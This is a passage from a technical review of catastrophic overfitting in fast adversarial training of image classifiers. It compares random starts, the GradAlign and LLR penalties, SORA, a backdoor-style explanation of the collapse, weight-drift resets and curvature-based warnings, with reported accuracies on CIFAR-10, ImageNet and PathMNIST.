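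Teymourian and colleagues found that the accuracy of a collapsed network trained at 8/255 dropped sharply under FGSM at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network fits the step length used in training.

A single convolutional filter can produce such bending. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one layer and four filters, and it also collapsed. One of the filters had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. On an unaltered image, most of the ReLUs that take this filter's output are off, so they contribute nothing to the gradient or the Hessian. A little noise switches nearly half of them on. Setting the filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

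### Why a random start helps

One explanation for why the random start helps was that it makes the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD training perturbation into a corner of the box, as FGSM does. Accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety inside the box did not matter.

They attribute the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations. At the recommended settings, it shortens the average perturbation by about 11%, to about the length of a plain 7/255 step. The linear model's leading error grows with the square of the length, so it falls by about 21%. Plain FGSM training with 7/255 steps, stopped before any collapse, reached 45.4% accuracy against 8/255 perturbations. Training with the random start reached 45.6%, and plain training with full 8/255 steps reached 36.4%.

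Teymourian and colleagues disagree, arguing that varied step lengths are important, but their own ablation on PathMNIST offers little support for this. Removing the random step lengths lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%. The rule that shortens steps where the loss curves mattered far more.

### Penalties that look inside the ball

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, is one minus the cosine between the gradients at the image and at a random point in the box. Adding it to FGSM training prevented the collapse at every CIFAR-10 radius up to 16/255, and at 24/255 and 32/255. Training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

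With two classes, the model's confidence changes only the gradient's length, which the cosine ignores. GradAlign therefore keeps working on images the model classifies confidently, where SOAR's penalty fades. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later found in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that aligning the logits instead of the gradients halves the training time and gives better results, and that adding noise to the images can replace the alignment.

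Qin and colleagues penalised the linear model's error at the point where it is largest. Their local linearity error is

γ = max over allowed d of |ℓ(x + d) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·d|

In the logistic example with F = 10, the quadratic model predicted a highest loss of 0.008, but γ is 7.4 because it uses the loss at other points in the ball. γ also tracks the collapse in accuracy under attack. The networks trained with one or two PGD steps had a loss that was far from linear (see "Adversarial training and the curvature of the loss") and 0.0% accuracy under the strongest attack. Those trained with 4, 8 or 16 steps had a loss much closer to linear and scored between 45.9% and 46.1%.

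The LLR method adds λγ + μ·|∇ℓ(x)·d*| to the loss, where γ is the largest error of the local linear model and d* is the perturbation that produces it. Even with μ = 0 and only two search steps, the network reached 44.5%. Two steps were enough when searching for the largest error, but not when searching for the highest loss.

Qin and colleagues explain why γ alone can suffice by using a different quadratic model, the Gauss–Newton model, which treats the logits as linear and keeps only the softmax curvature. If e is this model's error and p is the probability of the correct class, then |∇ℓ(x)·d| is at most √(2(γ + e)/p). A steep F makes the loss curve, so a nearly linear loss must also have a small slope. They add that the Gauss–Newton model may predict the loss better than the true second-order expansion farther from the image, although the true expansion must be better very close to it.

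On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and trained five times faster. At 16/255, LLR reached only 6.1% and adversarial training 6.3%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this radius is too large for the task, because the perturbed images visibly contain parts of objects from other classes. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce CURE's results and report that another group had failed to reproduce LLR's.

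### Causes proposed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work looks for the cause of the collapse in the training examples, the features the network learns and the path of the weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies training perturbations that FGSM computed to raise the loss but that lower it. For these images, the linear model predicts the wrong sign for the change in loss over the full step. A few such perturbations appear before the collapse, and the thesis penalises them to prevent it. The penalty worked on standard datasets, but when Teymourian and colleagues tested it on PathMNIST, accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.9%, compared with 35.5% for their own method, SORA.

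*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the class, and the paper reports class-specific triggers of this kind. These would explain why a network can be more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered images.

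*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracks the weights through the collapse. On a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. This explains why networks do not recover, but only partly why they leave the robust region. The paper's theory assumes that the weights drift at random, but the paper acknowledges that they drift in a consistent direction under plain FGSM training.

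Images with the smallest margins tended to fail first, and 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one. The images failed in a similar order in a second training run.

### Whether curvature predicts the collapse

The gradients at the start and end of the attack, which SORA uses to set its step length, can also warn of a collapse. Teymourian and colleagues measure the cosine between them. For a short step of size α in direction v, they derive

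1 − cosine ≈ ½α²·‖(Hv)⊥‖² ÷ ‖∇ℓ‖²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient. In the CIFAR-10 run they plot, the cosine began to drop at batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Gradient alignment dropped equally early but costs extra gradients. The share of perturbations that lower the loss reacted later.

Curvature therefore gives about 50 batches of warning before the collapse, roughly an eighth of an epoch at the usual batch size of 128. It detects bending that has already begun, so it can't predict the collapse while the network is still healthy. The signal probably comes from the full attack step crossing creases, the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear regions, rather than from the exact Hessian at the starting point. When two classes dominate, the loss Hessian has almost no component perpendicular to the gradient,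 so it can't explain the fall in the cosine.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* found that the angle between the training attack and a PGD perturbation gave a longer warning. The cosine of this angle fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, but no statistic recorded once per epoch gave a consistent warning. Weak attacks were misleading because accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% while ten steps broke the network.

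The paper measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after each epoch and, when this drops, resets the weights to their running average. This remedy does not depend on a forecast. The reset fails with plain FGSM training because the averaged model eventually collapses too, so the paper combines it with penalties on the difference between clean and adversarial logits. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs with these penalties alone collapsed. None of the four runs that also used the reset did, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%.
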